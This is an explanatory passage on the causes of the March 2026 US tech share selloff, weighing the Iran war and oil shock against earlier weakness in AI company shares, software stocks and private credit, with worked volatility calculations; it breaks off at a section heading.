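# The Iran war and earlier weakness in AI shares as causes of the March 2026 tech selloff

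## How US shares fell between October 2025 and March 2026

US share prices fell through most of March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and the price of oil rose by more than half. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 9.1% between its record close in late January and its low on 30 March. The Nasdaq Composite, which gives more weight to technology companies, fell 13.2% between its peak on 29 October 2025 and 30 March. Most market reports blamed the war. Some commentators, including the columnist Mark Hulbert, argued that the war had only exposed weaknesses in an expensive market that artificial intelligence (AI) companies had led upward.

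### The indexes and the terms

The S&P 500 covers about 500 companies and weights them by market value, so the biggest technology companies move it most. On 27 February 2026, for example, the chip designer Nvidia fell 4.2% and pulled the US market down more than any other company, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. stocks sink and oil prices rise* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite covers shares traded on the Nasdaq exchange and gives technology companies even more weight. Reports from that spring also cite the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies, and the Russell 2000, which follows smaller ones.

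Investors call Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla the Magnificent Seven. Shares in big technology companies have risen so much in recent years that both main indexes now depend on them more than they used to (Randewich, Reuters, 2026), and a fall in a few of them can pull down the whole index. Between 29 October and 26 March, a fund that tracks the seven lost 17% and the Nasdaq lost nearly 11%.

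A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Investors usually measure both using closing prices. In the Nasdaq's most recent bear market, the index had fallen almost 23% from its 2024 record by 7 April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world. None of the main US indexes came near a bear market in March 2026.

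Investors date a correction from the index's peak, but they can confirm it only once the index has closed 10% below that peak, which may be months later. The Nasdaq's correction is therefore dated from October, although it was not confirmed until late March.

A bubble is a period in which prices rise well above what expected profits justify, because buyers expect further rises. Closing prices are enough to identify a correction, but calling something a bubble also requires a judgement about what profits it was reasonable to expect.

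### From the October record to the eve of the war

The Nasdaq closed at 23,958.47 on 29 October 2025, up 24.1% for the year, and did not close higher again before the war. That day, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its main interest rate for the second time in 2025, and its chair, Jerome Powell, warned that a third cut in December was not certain. The Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 10/29/2025* (2025) described stocks as moving up and down near their record highs.

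The S&P 500 kept rising slowly, reaching 6,978.60 on 27 January 2026, 1.3% above its level three months before. More of its companies fell than rose that day. The Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 1/27/2026* (2026) reported that gains for Apple and Microsoft helped to offset steep losses among health insurers. The Nasdaq also rose that day but finished 0.6% below its October record.

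The S&P 500 fell in February, its second losing month in ten. On Friday 27 February, the last trading day before the war, the index closed at 6,878.88, 1.4% below its record, and the Nasdaq closed 5.4% below its own. The Associated Press listed the selling of shares in companies that AI might displace first among its reasons for that day's losses. It also cited a bad report on wholesale inflation and noted that tension between the United States and Iran was pushing up oil prices.

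The S&P 500 fell 0.4% in the week ending that Friday, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/27/2026* (2026). It then fell 2.0%, 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.1% in the four weeks to 27 March, making this its longest run of weekly losses in nearly four years. The first of the five weeks ended before the war began, so the war cannot explain the whole run. That week's loss was also by far the smallest and would hardly have attracted notice by itself.

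### The war, from the first strikes to the ceasefire

The war began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February, according to News On AIR's *Price of Brent crude surged past 115 US dollars a barrel* (2026). That was a Saturday, so US markets first traded on the news on Monday 2 March. The close on 27 February is therefore a convenient dividing line between prices before and during the war, but not an exact one, because the United States had already massed aircraft and warships in the Middle East and oil traders had begun to allow for a conflict.

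Within days Iran had effectively stopped cargo traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf that normally carries a fifth of the world's oil. An Associated Press report of 13 March in Newsday (2026) dated the closure to "just over a week" earlier, in the first days of March. Producers that could not ship their crude cut output, and the research firm Rystad Energy estimated that more than 12 million barrels of oil equivalent a day had gone offline by the time of that report. Brent crude, the international benchmark, kept rising even after the International Energy Agency announced that its members would release a record 400 million barrels from emergency reserves.

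US shares had their worst week since October in the first week of fighting. On 6 March, oil reached its highest price since 2023 and a weak report on the US job market came out (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/6/2026*, 2026). By 20 March, traders had given up nearly all their bets that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in 2026. Before the war, they had been betting heavily on at least two cuts (Associated Press, *High oil prices send Wall Street sharply lower*, 2026).

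Prices then rose and fell with diplomatic news. Iran rejected a US ceasefire offer in the last full week of March, and Trump gave it ten more days to reopen the strait, threatening to destroy its energy plants if it did not. On the weekend of 28–29 March the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, entered the war by attacking Israel. The mood improved on 31 March after unconfirmed reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, was ready to end the war in return for guarantees. Other reports suggested that the United States might stop fighting without fully reopening the strait.

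The ceasefire came in early April. Trump's deadline for Iran was still pending when oil trading closed on 7 April, according to Bloomberg's *Oil Edges Higher in Choppy Trading Before Trump’s Iran Deadline* (2026). By 15 April the US and Iran had a truce and, regional officials said, had agreed in principle to extend it. The S&P 500 closed at a record that day, according to Choe's *Wall Street hits record as S&P 500 continues 2-week rally* (2026).

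### Closing levels and oil prices

The table gives closing levels for both indexes, their distance from their respective records, and the settlement price of Brent.

| Date | What it marks | S&P 500 | Below January record | Nasdaq Composite | Below October record | Brent, $ a barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Nasdaq record | 6,890.59 | – | 23,958.47 | – | 64.92 |
| 27 January 2026 | S&P 500 record | 6,978.60 | – | 23,817.10 | 0.6% | 67.57 |
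| 27 February | Last close before the war | 6,878.88 | 1.4% | 22,668.21 | 5.4% | 72.48 |
| 13 March | Third losing week ends | 6,632.19 | 5.0% | 22,105.36 | 7.7% | 103.14 |
| 20 March | Fourth losing week ends | 6,506.48 | 6.8% | 21,647.61 | 9.6% | 112.19 |
| 26 March | Nasdaq correction confirmed | 6,477.16 | 7.2% | 21,408.08 | 10.6% | 108.01 |
| 27 March | Fifth losing week ends | 6,368.85 | 8.7% | 20,948.36 | 12.6% | 112.57 |
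| 30 March | Low of the fall | 6,343.72 | 9.1% | 20,794.64 | 13.2% | 112.78 |

The two oil prices from before February come from The Star's *Oil settles higher on large drop in US stockpiles* (2025) and The Nation's *Oil prices jump 3% after US winter storm disrupts production* (2026). The price for 26 March is calculated from Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months* (2026), which reported a rise of 4.22% to $112.57 on 27 March. The settlement price for 30 March comes from CommBank's *Brent eyes record rise as US oil also climbs above $US100* (2026).

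Brent crude has several prices at once because traders buy and sell futures, which are contracts for oil to be delivered in a particular month. In calm times neighbouring months cost about the same, but in March 2026 they did not. An Associated Press report in the Tribune Chronicle (2026) put Brent at $105.32 on 27 March, seven dollars below the Reuters figure for the same day, probably because AP was quoting oil for June delivery and Reuters oil for May. On 31 March, the last day of trading in the May contract, May oil settled at $118.35 and June oil at $103.97, according to Reuters' *WTI, June Brent crude futures settle down* (2026). The table uses the price for the nearest delivery month throughout.

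In early April the spot price of Brent, the price of physical cargoes, rose to more than $25 above the front-month futures price, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Brent crude oil spot prices surge past futures price in April* (2026). The agency thought this probably reflected an extreme shortage in the very short term. The June futures price was lower because traders expected oil for later delivery to be less scarce.

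### What the close of 6,632 marked

The S&P 500 closed at 6,632.19 on 13 March, 5.0% below its January record, halfway to a correction, and 3.6% below its last close before the war. It was down 3.1% for the year, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/13/2026* (2026). Over the next eleven trading days, the S&P 500 fell another 4.3% and the Nasdaq another 5.9%. Anyone explaining the market on the weekend of 14 March had therefore seen a little over half of the S&P 500's eventual decline from its record.

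Losses then grew heavier. On 20 March the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 2% (AM 920 The Answer, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/20/2026*, 2026), and the Russell 2000 became the first main index to confirm a correction. Thursday 26 March was the worst day for US stocks since the war began (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 3/26/2026*, 2026). The Nasdaq fell 2.4% that day and confirmed its own correction.

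Even that day's selling had more than one cause. Meta, one of the biggest drags on the index, fell 8% after two verdicts held it liable for harm to young users. Nvidia fell 4.2% and Alphabet 3.4%. Randewich described the war as the main cause of the selling, but said investors were also worried about how long the heavy spending on AI infrastructure was taking to pay off.

On Friday 27 March the S&P 500 lost another 1.7%, according to AM 920 The Answer's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). The Dow joined the Nasdaq in a correction, and all three indexes closed at their lowest level in more than six months. On Monday 30 March the S&P 500 rose 0.9% early in the day but ended 0.4% down at 6,343.72. The Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/30/2026* (2026) attributed this to uncertainty about when the war might end.

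The S&P 500 did not have a correction on closing prices. A 10% fall from its January record would have meant a close of about 6,281, and its lowest close was about 63 points higher. In April, Choe wrote that the index had fallen "nearly 10%" but still called the drop a correction, which is looser than the usual definition. An Associated Press report that Newsday (2026) carried on 30 March applied the 10% rule only to the Dow and the Nasdaq.

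The calendar-month figures can also mislead. The S&P 500 lost 5.1% in March, according to S&P Global's *Major US stock indexes fall over 5% in March* (2026), which is a smaller fall than the one in the table. Part of the difference arises because the index was already 1.4% below its record when March began. About two-thirds of the difference comes from 31 March, when the index jumped 2.91% on the reports that the fighting might end. At the previous day's close, it had been down 7.8% for the month.

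### Cause or exposure

How much of the fall came before the war depends on the index. The S&P 500 was within 1.4% of a record when the bombing started, and nearly all of its fall came afterwards. The Nasdaq had already been below its peak for four months, and about half of the loss that put it in a correction on 26 March came before the first strike. By the usual convention, that correction began on 29 October, but the start date doesn't establish whether the war caused the March fall or exposed a decline that was already under way. Without the war, the Nasdaq might have returned to its record in the spring, in which case 29 October would not count as the start of a correction, or it might have kept falling.

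## Mark Hulbert's argument that the market was already near a top

Mark Hulbert, who writes for the financial news site MarketWatch and runs a service that audits the returns of investment newsletters, thought the decline was under way before the first strike on Iran. In the MarketWatch article *This 'uncanny' S&P 500 chart suggests a bubble is bursting* (2026), he acknowledged that Iran and the price of oil might have triggered the fall in shares, but argued that signs of weakness had appeared well before that.

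His argument depends on the difference between a trigger, the event that sets off a fall in prices, and a vulnerability, an existing condition that makes a shock do more damage. Hulbert identifies bubbles by the conditions that make a market fragile, not by the events that end them. He argued that US shares had shown those conditions by the end of February, and took his evidence from a note that Vincent Deluard had written for StoneX, a financial services company. If he was right on both counts, the war explains the timing of the fall but not the market's earlier fragility.

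MarketWatch appears to have published the column on the morning of Monday 9 March, and the copies dated 15 March are reposts. By 9 March the S&P 500 had been through one week of wartime trading and stood about 3.4% below its January record, a little over a third of the eventual decline. Hulbert therefore wrote before most of the decline, which counts in his favour. But he was reading a great deal into a small loss, since markets often lose 3% or 4% without a bubble bursting.

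Defining a bubble by its fragility also leaves out the usual test of whether prices have outrun expected profits. A market can be fragile even at fair prices, for instance when investors have borrowed heavily, and overpriced markets can stay calm for years. The signs Hulbert took from Deluard all concern share price movements, not profits. They could show that the market was fragile, but calling it a bubble would require other evidence, such as valuations or statistical tests for explosive price growth.

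Another problem with leaving the trigger out of the definition is that, after almost any big fall, someone can look back and find an earlier weakness. Deluard's note largely avoids this objection because he wrote it in late February, before the war.

### Deluard's evidence from late February

The note was part of a wider case that Deluard, StoneX's director of global macro strategy, was making early in 2026, when he also set out a "three-bubble thesis for 2026" on the finance podcast Forward Guidance. In the note he pointed out that the market's momentum had been slowing for five months, that volatility had risen, and that investors had been moving into shares of small companies and value shares, which are cheap relative to the company's profits or assets. He also compared the S&P 500's chart with its chart from early 2000, shortly before the boom in internet shares ended.

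Closing levels support Hulbert's point about momentum. After a steep rise earlier in 2025, the S&P 500 was almost flat over the four months to 27 February, closing 0.2% below its 29 October level, and the Nasdaq fell. But a long flat stretch may be a pause or a peak, and investors usually can't tell which until it ends.

John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, had noticed the same move into small-company and value shares. In a note of 20 February, which Fortune (2026) reported, he wrote that these shares and defensive ones, whose profits depend little on the economy, had been doing better than large, fast-growing companies. He thought this echoed the late stages of the dot-com boom, and he and Deluard made that comparison within days of each other, from much the same evidence. Yet Higgins forecast that the bubble would burst in 2027. The shift may be a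 sign of a late boom, but it is little help in predicting when the boom will end.

Higgins wrote that small-company and value shares might outperform "for a very long time" after the bubble burst, as they had after the dot-com boom. In March 2026, however, small-company shares also fell, and the Russell 2000 confirmed a correction six days before the Nasdaq did. This early pattern differs from the one that followed the dot-com boom, although a month is a short test of a forecast about years.

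### The chart of early 2000

The headline of Hulbert's column emphasized the "uncanny" chart, which is the weakest part of the case. Deluard himself compared such chart analogies to "astrology".

He had good reason, because an analyst who wants a match for the past few months can search decades of prices and choose where the comparison starts, how long it runs and how to scale the two lines. With that much freedom, a close match is likely to turn up by luck. Suppose an analyst might try 20 distinct episodes in market history, each with a 5% chance of resembling the present by accident. The chance of at least one accidental match is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Any two series that climb, flatten and start to wobble will look alike, even if they did so for different reasons.

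Even a match found without searching for one would be a single case. To learn anything from it, an analyst would need to find every past period that resembled the winter of 2025–26 just as closely, including those forgotten because nothing happened afterwards, and count how many led to a crash. The year 2000 comes to mind because it ended badly, and choosing it for that reason assumes what the comparison is supposed to show.

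The resemblance still has some value as a reason to compare the two periods. They may share real similarities, such as high hopes for a new technology and an index that a few companies dominate. But those similarities would then be the evidence, and the shape of the chart would add little to them.

### Why a record-low correlation can hide risk

Deluard's best evidence was his finding that the average correlation among the 100 largest stocks had dropped to 8.5%, a record low, compared with the usual 30 to 40%. Correlation measures how closely two stocks move together, from −100% for exact opposites to 100% for perfect agreement, and Deluard's figure is the average across all pairs of the 100 stocks. At 8.5%, the big companies' shares were moving almost independently of one another in February.

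Low correlation makes an index look calm, because one company's gain offsets another's loss. The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Take an index of N stocks with equal weights, each with volatility s (the annualised standard deviation of its returns), and let c be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the index, which is the square of its volatility, has N terms for the stocks' own variances, each equal to s²/N². It also has N(N − 1) terms for the ways in which the stocks move together, each equal on average to cs²/N². Adding them up gives:

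index variance = s²[c + (1 − c)/N]

With 100 stocks, each with a volatility of 30%, and an average correlation of 0.085, the bracket comes to 0.085 + 0.00915, or about 0.094. Multiplying its square root, 0.307, by 30% gives an index volatility of 9.2%. If the correlation returns to 0.35, the bracket rises to 0.3565 and index volatility to 17.9%. The index is then almost twice as volatile, although no single stock has become more volatile. If the correlation stayed at 0.085, every stock's volatility would have to rise from 30% to about 58% to produce the same result.

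The formula also implies that diversification removes only the risk that companies do not share. Only the second term in the bracket shrinks as the number of stocks grows, so an index of thousands of such stocks would still have a volatility of about 8.7% at the February correlation and 17.7% at the higher one.

Real indexes do not weight their members equally. The formula can account for this by replacing 1/N with the sum of the squared weights, which is larger when a few companies dominate. If the weights were as concentrated as those of an equal-weighted index of 30 stocks, volatility would rise from 10.2% to 18.3%. Concentration therefore makes initial volatility slightly higher but hardly changes the size of the increase.

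The 30% volatility figure for single stocks may be too low for early 2026. Finviz's *A 'Supersonic Tsunami' Looms For The Stock Market, Expert Warns* reported on 13 February that the S&P 500 had been roughly flat over a month in which its average member moved 10.8%. If returns follow a normal distribution, an average monthly move of that size implies an annual volatility of about 47%. The same rise in correlation would then raise the index's volatility from about 14% to 28%. Deluard could report rising volatility and record-low correlation at the same time because individual stocks had become much more volatile, but their gains and losses had mostly offset each other in the index.

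An average correlation of 8.5% can arise because shares move independently or because they form opposing camps. For example, if 100 stocks fall into two groups of 50, with a correlation of 40% inside each group and −22% between the groups, the average over all pairs is just under 9%. Investors had been sorting companies into winners and losers from AI that winter, so opposing camps may be the better explanation. If so, the index stayed calm because money was moving from one camp to the other, and news that was bad for both would end that calm.

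### From low correlation to a crash

Hulbert needed this argument to show that the market was ready to fall, but the arithmetic shows only that the index could become much more volatile, in either direction. A volatility of 9.2% a year corresponds to a typical monthly move of about 2.7%, and 17.9% to about 5.2%. The S&P 500 lost 5.1% in March, which would be rare at the lower volatility, nearly two standard deviations from the average, but an ordinary bad month at the higher one. Low correlation can therefore explain why the index looked safer than it was, but not why it fell.

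The example also holds each stock's volatility at 30% while the correlation rises, but correlation can return to normal in other ways. Each stock's movements are partly shared with the whole market and partly its own, and average correlation is roughly the shared part's proportion of the total variance. That proportion can rise because the shared part grows, as when a shock hits all companies together, or because the companies' own news dies down. The table shows how each path would affect the index of 100 stocks.

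| Situation | Average correlation | Shared volatility | Company's own volatility | Total for one stock | Index volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8.5% | 8.7% | 28.7% | 30.0% | 9.2% |
| Total for each stock stays the same | 35% | 17.7% | 24.2% | 30.0% | 17.9% |
| A common shock arrives and company news continues as before | 35% | 21.1% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 21.3% |
| Company news dies down and there is no common shock | 35% | 8.7% | 11.9% | 14.8% | 8.8% |

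In the last row, the correlation has returned to normal and the index is slightly less volatile than at the start. A return to the usual 30 to 40% is therefore dangerous only if something moves most shares at once. Large rises in correlation usually happen this way, when investors sell everything because of a recession, a financial crisis or a war. The rise in correlation is then more a symptom of the shock than a cause of the fall.

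Deluard's correlation figure supports Hulbert's claim that the market was fragile, but it also implies that a selloff required a shock common to most stocks, whereas Hulbert had treated the trigger as secondary. The closing of the Strait of Hormuz was such a shock, since more expensive oil and higher interest rates affect nearly every company. Bad news about AI might have had the same effect, because so much of the index depended on a few technology companies.

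Low correlation may also do harm less directly, by encouraging investors to take bigger risks. In 22V Research's *Supersonic Tsunami* (2026), Jordi Visser wrote in February that calm readings from risk models had let funds build up very large positions, which they might have to sell in a hurry. Something similar happens with put options on an index, which pay out when the index drops. Their price depends partly on how closely traders expect the index's members to move together. A July commentary on FXStreet (2026) warned that these options were cheap only because sellers assumed a correlation in single digits. It made the same calculation as above, with correlation rising to the mid-30s.

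That commentary is also evidence against using low correlation to time a fall, because low correlation can last for years and return within months of a selloff. By July, after the market had fallen in March and recovered, the correlation built into option prices was in single digits again. Visser said covariance, the tendency of shares to move together, had already been low for a couple of years.

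### Other warnings before the war

Visser, who heads a research group at 22V, probably held the view closest to Hulbert's and Deluard's. He had built a model that gives a warning when the relationships between assets suddenly change while the market looks calm on the surface. The market counts as calm when the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect, is low and the S&P 500 is above its 50-day average. The model gave 20 to 25 warnings between 2023 and 2025, or less than one a month, and 12 to 15 in the first six weeks of 2026. Visser attributed the stress to AI, which was making investors doubt the long-term value of software companies, and he thought each shock was making the market less resilient.

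The tenfold rise in warnings reflects perhaps one or two independent episodes, because it covers only six weeks of trading. Most of the warnings came in the first half of February, and warnings a few days apart may all reflect one disturbance. Finviz also reported a test on past data in which the S&P 500 had "ugly" median returns two to three months after the spread between stocks' returns reached similar extremes. For a signal in mid-February, that implied weakness between mid-April and mid-May. The fall came earlier, and by that period the S&P 500 was back at a record.

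The warnings from Deluard, Visser and the analysts Finviz cited overlap a good deal, because low correlation, a wide spread between stocks and unstable covariances are different measures of the same behaviour. They are therefore not independent evidence, but they do show that the view was circulating before the war and that Hulbert did not construct it to fit the news from Iran.

Not everyone who studies bubbles agreed with Hulbert's argument. Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian said in February that there was no bubble. By June he had grown more worried, according to Fortune (2026), partly because the spread of returns across stocks had reached 15.0% in April and 15.6% in May. Since 1995, only December 1999 and February 2000 had higher readings, and the average was 7.6%. By this measure, the market in May 2026, which had already recovered its losses from the war, resembled early 2000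 more closely than Lamont had thought it did in February. If that resemblance is meaningful, Hulbert and Deluard may have been early.

### What Hulbert wrote in October

Hulbert returned to the subject in two columns that autumn. In MarketWatch's *Investors worry the bull market is getting old* (2026), published on 12 October, he marked the fourth anniversary of the current bull market, the long rise in share prices that began in October 2022. He used the calendar of the research firm Ned Davis Research, which counts 38 bull markets since 1900, only five of which lasted as long. By that count the bull market survived March, so that month did not bring the bursting that the headline of 9 March had suggested.

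He also argued that neither the age of a bull market nor the size of its gains is a reason to expect its end. The S&P 500 had returned 131% in four years, including dividends, but Hulbert cited work by Edward McQuarrie and William Bernstein that found many better four-year periods since the late 1700s. This is consistent with his argument in March, which relied on how prices were behaving and not on how far they had risen. His October list of what does end bull markets is less consistent with that argument, because it included external shocks "such as a war or pandemic" alongside recessions and investor exuberance. In March he had treated the war as the trigger for a fall with deeper causes, not as a cause in its own right.

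The second column, MarketWatch's *Bull markets tend to peak with a whimper, not a bang* (2026), came eight days later and, unlike the chart of 2000, averaged many cases. Hulbert compared the 50 trading days before each major turning point since 2000. Before the bottoms, the S&P 500 fell steeply and market-timing advisers cut their recommended holdings of shares by 20 percentage points. Before the tops, the index was largely flat and these advisers raised their recommended holdings by less than four points. He concluded that tops tend to come with exhaustion and even indifference, and that investors who wait for a dramatic signal will miss them.

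The S&P 500 had barely risen in the three months before its January 2026 record, and Hulbert could fairly have said the market was losing momentum. But it was not a top, since the index was setting new records by mid-April. Because flat markets are common and tops are rare, most flat stretches must not lead to a top.

Hulbert drew a similar conclusion in October. The S&P 500 was then less than 2% below its record, the Dow and the Nasdaq were each about 4% below theirs, and the VIX was below average. He wrote that these conditions were consistent with the approach to earlier tops, so a top could not be ruled out, but they did not mean that one was imminent. He told readers to look elsewhere for signs. He also reported a forecast from Hayes Martin, who runs the advisory firm Market Extremes, that the S&P 500 would soon fall by 10 to 15%, though Martin did not expect that fall to end the bull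 market.

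## What was going wrong for AI companies' shares before the war

Hulbert and Deluard inferred the market's weakness from price movements. Investors also had more specific worries about AI in January and February 2026. The largest technology companies were borrowing to spend money they might never earn back from AI, and AI products might ruin other businesses. Analysts and reporters described most of these worries before 28 February, so this account depends little on hindsight.

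### Spending plans of $650 billion

The companies that build and run the largest data centres, which investors call hyperscalers, raised their capital spending plans for 2026 within about ten days of one another. Capital spending is money put into long-lived assets, which for these companies are mostly data centres and chips. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 February that Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion, Alphabet nearly $185 billion (about double its 2025 total) and Amazon $200 billion. *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (Bloomberg, 2026) put the total, including Microsoft, at about $650 billion. The increase over 2025 was about 60%, according to *The Iran war turned Mag 7 stocks into dip-buying bait* (Roytburg, 2026).

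Capital spending reduces free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after it pays for investments. The four companies' free cash flow fell from $237 billion in 2024 to $200 billion in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Tech AI spending approaches $700 billion in 2026, cash taking big hit* (2026). TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that Amazon's might be negative by more than $17 billion in 2026. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore called the decline a "yellow flag" and said it would be a red flag if free cash flow turned negative for all the hyperscalers combined, according to Edwards's *Big Tech approaches ‘red flag’ moment* (2026). Alphabet's free cash flow later turned negative in the second quarter, Fortune (2026) reported in July.

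The effect of higher spending on a company's value depends on what investors expect the spending to earn. Suppose a company spends an extra $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, and its investors require a return of 10% a year. The equipment must bring in about $26.4 billion in cash each year to be worth what it cost. If investors expect only $20 billion a year, they will value the equipment at about $76 billion, and announcing the purchase should reduce the company's market value by about $24 billion.

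On the same assumptions, $650 billion of spending would have to bring in about $171 billion a year, nearly as much as the four companies' combined free cash flow in 2025. The figure is rough because buildings last longer than chips and the companies would have made some of these investments without AI. But it explains how a company's shares could fall on the same day it beat profit forecasts. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life, so most of a spending increase reduces profits only in later years.

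Professional investors had been growing uneasy about company spending for months. In BofA's November 2025 survey of fund managers, a net 20% said companies were investing too much, a view they had not held since 2005 (Fortune, 2025). By February the share had risen to about 35%, the highest in two decades of data (Bloomberg, *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High*, 2026).

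### Microsoft's results in January and Nvidia's in February

Microsoft reported its results on 28 January, the day after the S&P 500's record close. Revenue had risen 17% to $81.3 billion, and adjusted earnings of $4.14 a share beat the $3.91 that analysts expected. The next day the shares fell 10%, which took $357 billion off the company's value. Only Nvidia had ever lost more in a day, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026).

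GeekWire (2026) gave several reasons for the fall. Capital spending had risen 66% from a year earlier, to $37.5 billion in the quarter. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 38%, a little less than investors had privately hoped. Only about 3% of Microsoft 365 subscriptions included Copilot, the company's paid AI assistant. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accounted for 45% of the $625 billion of contracted work that Microsoft had not yet delivered.

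The OpenAI figure meant that Microsoft's future revenue was less certain than the size of the backlog suggested, because OpenAI was still losing money and needed outside funding to meet its commitments. In early February, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company's agreement to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was "never a commitment" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,’ BofA says*).

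Several analysts thought investors had overreacted to Microsoft's results. Morningstar kept its estimate of the shares' fair value at $600, against a price of about $430, and Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush called the fall a chance to buy. But even Ives lowered his target price and said investors had wanted less spending and quicker income from AI but got the opposite.

Nvidia's results four weeks later were stronger still. It reported record quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion and forecast $78 billion for the next quarter, above the $72.6 billion analysts had expected, according to Reuters' *Nvidia shares fall as upbeat forecasts fail to excite investors* (2026). But its shares fell 5.5% on 26 February, their biggest one-day fall since April 2025. They fell another 4.2% the next day, losing about 9.5% in total over the last two trading days before the war.

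Nvidia's shares also fell, although it sells chips to the hyperscalers and should have benefited from the spending that hurt Microsoft's shares. Investors worried that these customers might stop buying if they could not earn their money back. Investors were also uneasy about rival chips, including ones the hyperscalers were designing, and about Nvidia's investments in other AI companies, according to Singh (2026), in *Nvidia shares fall as investors fret over returns, look past strong results*.

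Huang answered that "compute is revenues", because companies cannot sell AI services without computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that he was confident his customers' cash flow would grow. His argument shows that AI companies need computing power, but not that their revenue will exceed its cost, which was the point in dispute.

Other companies' shares were mixed. On 26 February, seven stocks in the S&P 500 rose for every three that fell, and Nvidia alone caused more than four-fifths of the index's loss, according to the Associated Press' *The worst day for Nvidia’s stock since last spring*. Investors were still willing to buy shares in AI suppliers whose profits they trusted. On 27 February, Dell rose 21.8% on record demand for AI servers, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 18.6% after a disappointing forecast, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Close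 the Week in the Red*.

### The selloff in software shares

Software companies had a different problem. Many sell software as a service (SaaS), meaning customers pay a subscription to use a program over the internet, often for each employee. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, threaten that income because customers could use them to write their own software, or new competitors could use them to copy an existing product cheaply.

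Software shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, according to *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), the overview chapter of a quarterly review from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The selling was heaviest around the start of February, just after the AI developer Anthropic released legal, financial and marketing tools for its office agent, Claude Cowork. On 2 February Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, argued that AI now wrote and managed business software so well that many software-as-a-service companies might become irrelevant.

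Traders at the investment bank Jefferies named the result the "SaaSpocalypse". *The Stock Market Has No Idea What's Coming* (Romero, 2026) reports that the S&P 500's software and services companies lost roughly $830 billion in value between 28 January and 6 February. Fear of AI competition probably accounts for only part of that loss, because the total includes Microsoft, which lost $357 billion on 29 January, largely for other reasons.

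The selling soon spread to insurers, wealth managers, trucking firms and commercial property companies. On 12 February the S&P 500 had one of its worst days since Thanksgiving. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/13/2026* (2026) linked the fall to worries about AI upending other industries. In nearly all these cases investors were acting on a forecast. On 25 February Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, reported higher profits than analysts expected. Its shares rose 4% the next day but were still down almost 25% for the year.

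### How software's troubles reached private credit

Software companies had borrowed heavily from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and usually hold the loans until they fall due. According to the BIS, loans to SaaS companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19% of all direct lending. Some of these borrowers would be unable to repay if they lost their customers to AI.

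Most private credit funds publish little, but business development companies, which make similar loans, have listed shares and report their holdings every quarter. Their shares fell by about 10% on average between October and February. Those with more software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than the others, which suggests that investors were reacting to software in particular, not just to lending in general.

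On 18 February the investment firm Blue Owl ended quarterly withdrawals, which it had planned to resume, from one of its funds for individual investors. The fund would instead pay investors back as it collected or sold loans, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl Halts Redemptions on Private Credit Retail Fund* (2026). Blue Owl's shares fell 5.9% the next day, and shares in Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR fell too, as Bloomberg's *Asset Manager Shares Sink as Blue Owl Curbs Fund Redemptions* (2026) reported.

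Craig Packer, Blue Owl's co-president, objected to the word "halting". According to The Edge Singapore, he said the firm was speeding up repayment by returning 30% to investors instead of buying back 5% of the shares each quarter. His account and the critics' could both be true, because investors could get money back sooner and still lose the right to decide when to leave. Blue Owl had just sold $1.4 billion of loans from three funds for about 99.7% of their face value, according to InvestmentNews' *Blue Owl asset sale sends shockwaves through private credit* (2026). That price is evidence against large losses, but perhaps weak evidence, because a fund that needs cash may sell its best loans first.

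Even a suspicion of losses can start a run on such a fund. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and values its loans at $100, but the loans are worth only $90. If the holders of 20 shares withdraw at the official price, they take out $20. The other 80 shares are then worth $70, or 87.5 cents each, so the investors who stay bear the whole loss. Anyone who doubts the official value therefore has a reason to leave early. Limiting withdrawals protects the investors who remain but may also alarm them.

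The worry had spread to banks by 27 February, when an index of large bank shares fell 4.9% over AI and private credit, its worst day since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Shares Walloped by More AI and ‘Cockroach’ Credit Woes* (2026). LPL Financial's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026) attributed the fall in shares to possible credit losses and fears of AI-related job losses. US government bond prices rose despite a bad inflation report, which would normally have pushed them down. Tension with Iran may have added to the demand for safe bonds.

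Withdrawal requests became much larger after the war began. In the first quarter of 2026, investors asked to redeem 21.9% of the shares in Blue Owl's largest such fund and 40.7% of those in its technology fund, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl BDCs Impose Caps After Facing 41%, 22% Requests to Exit* (2026). Only one month of that quarter fell during the war, and the figures do not separate it from the other two. But investors in the technology fund had already asked to redeem 15.4% in the last quarter of 2025, so that fund was under strain before the war.

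### How the hyperscalers borrowed

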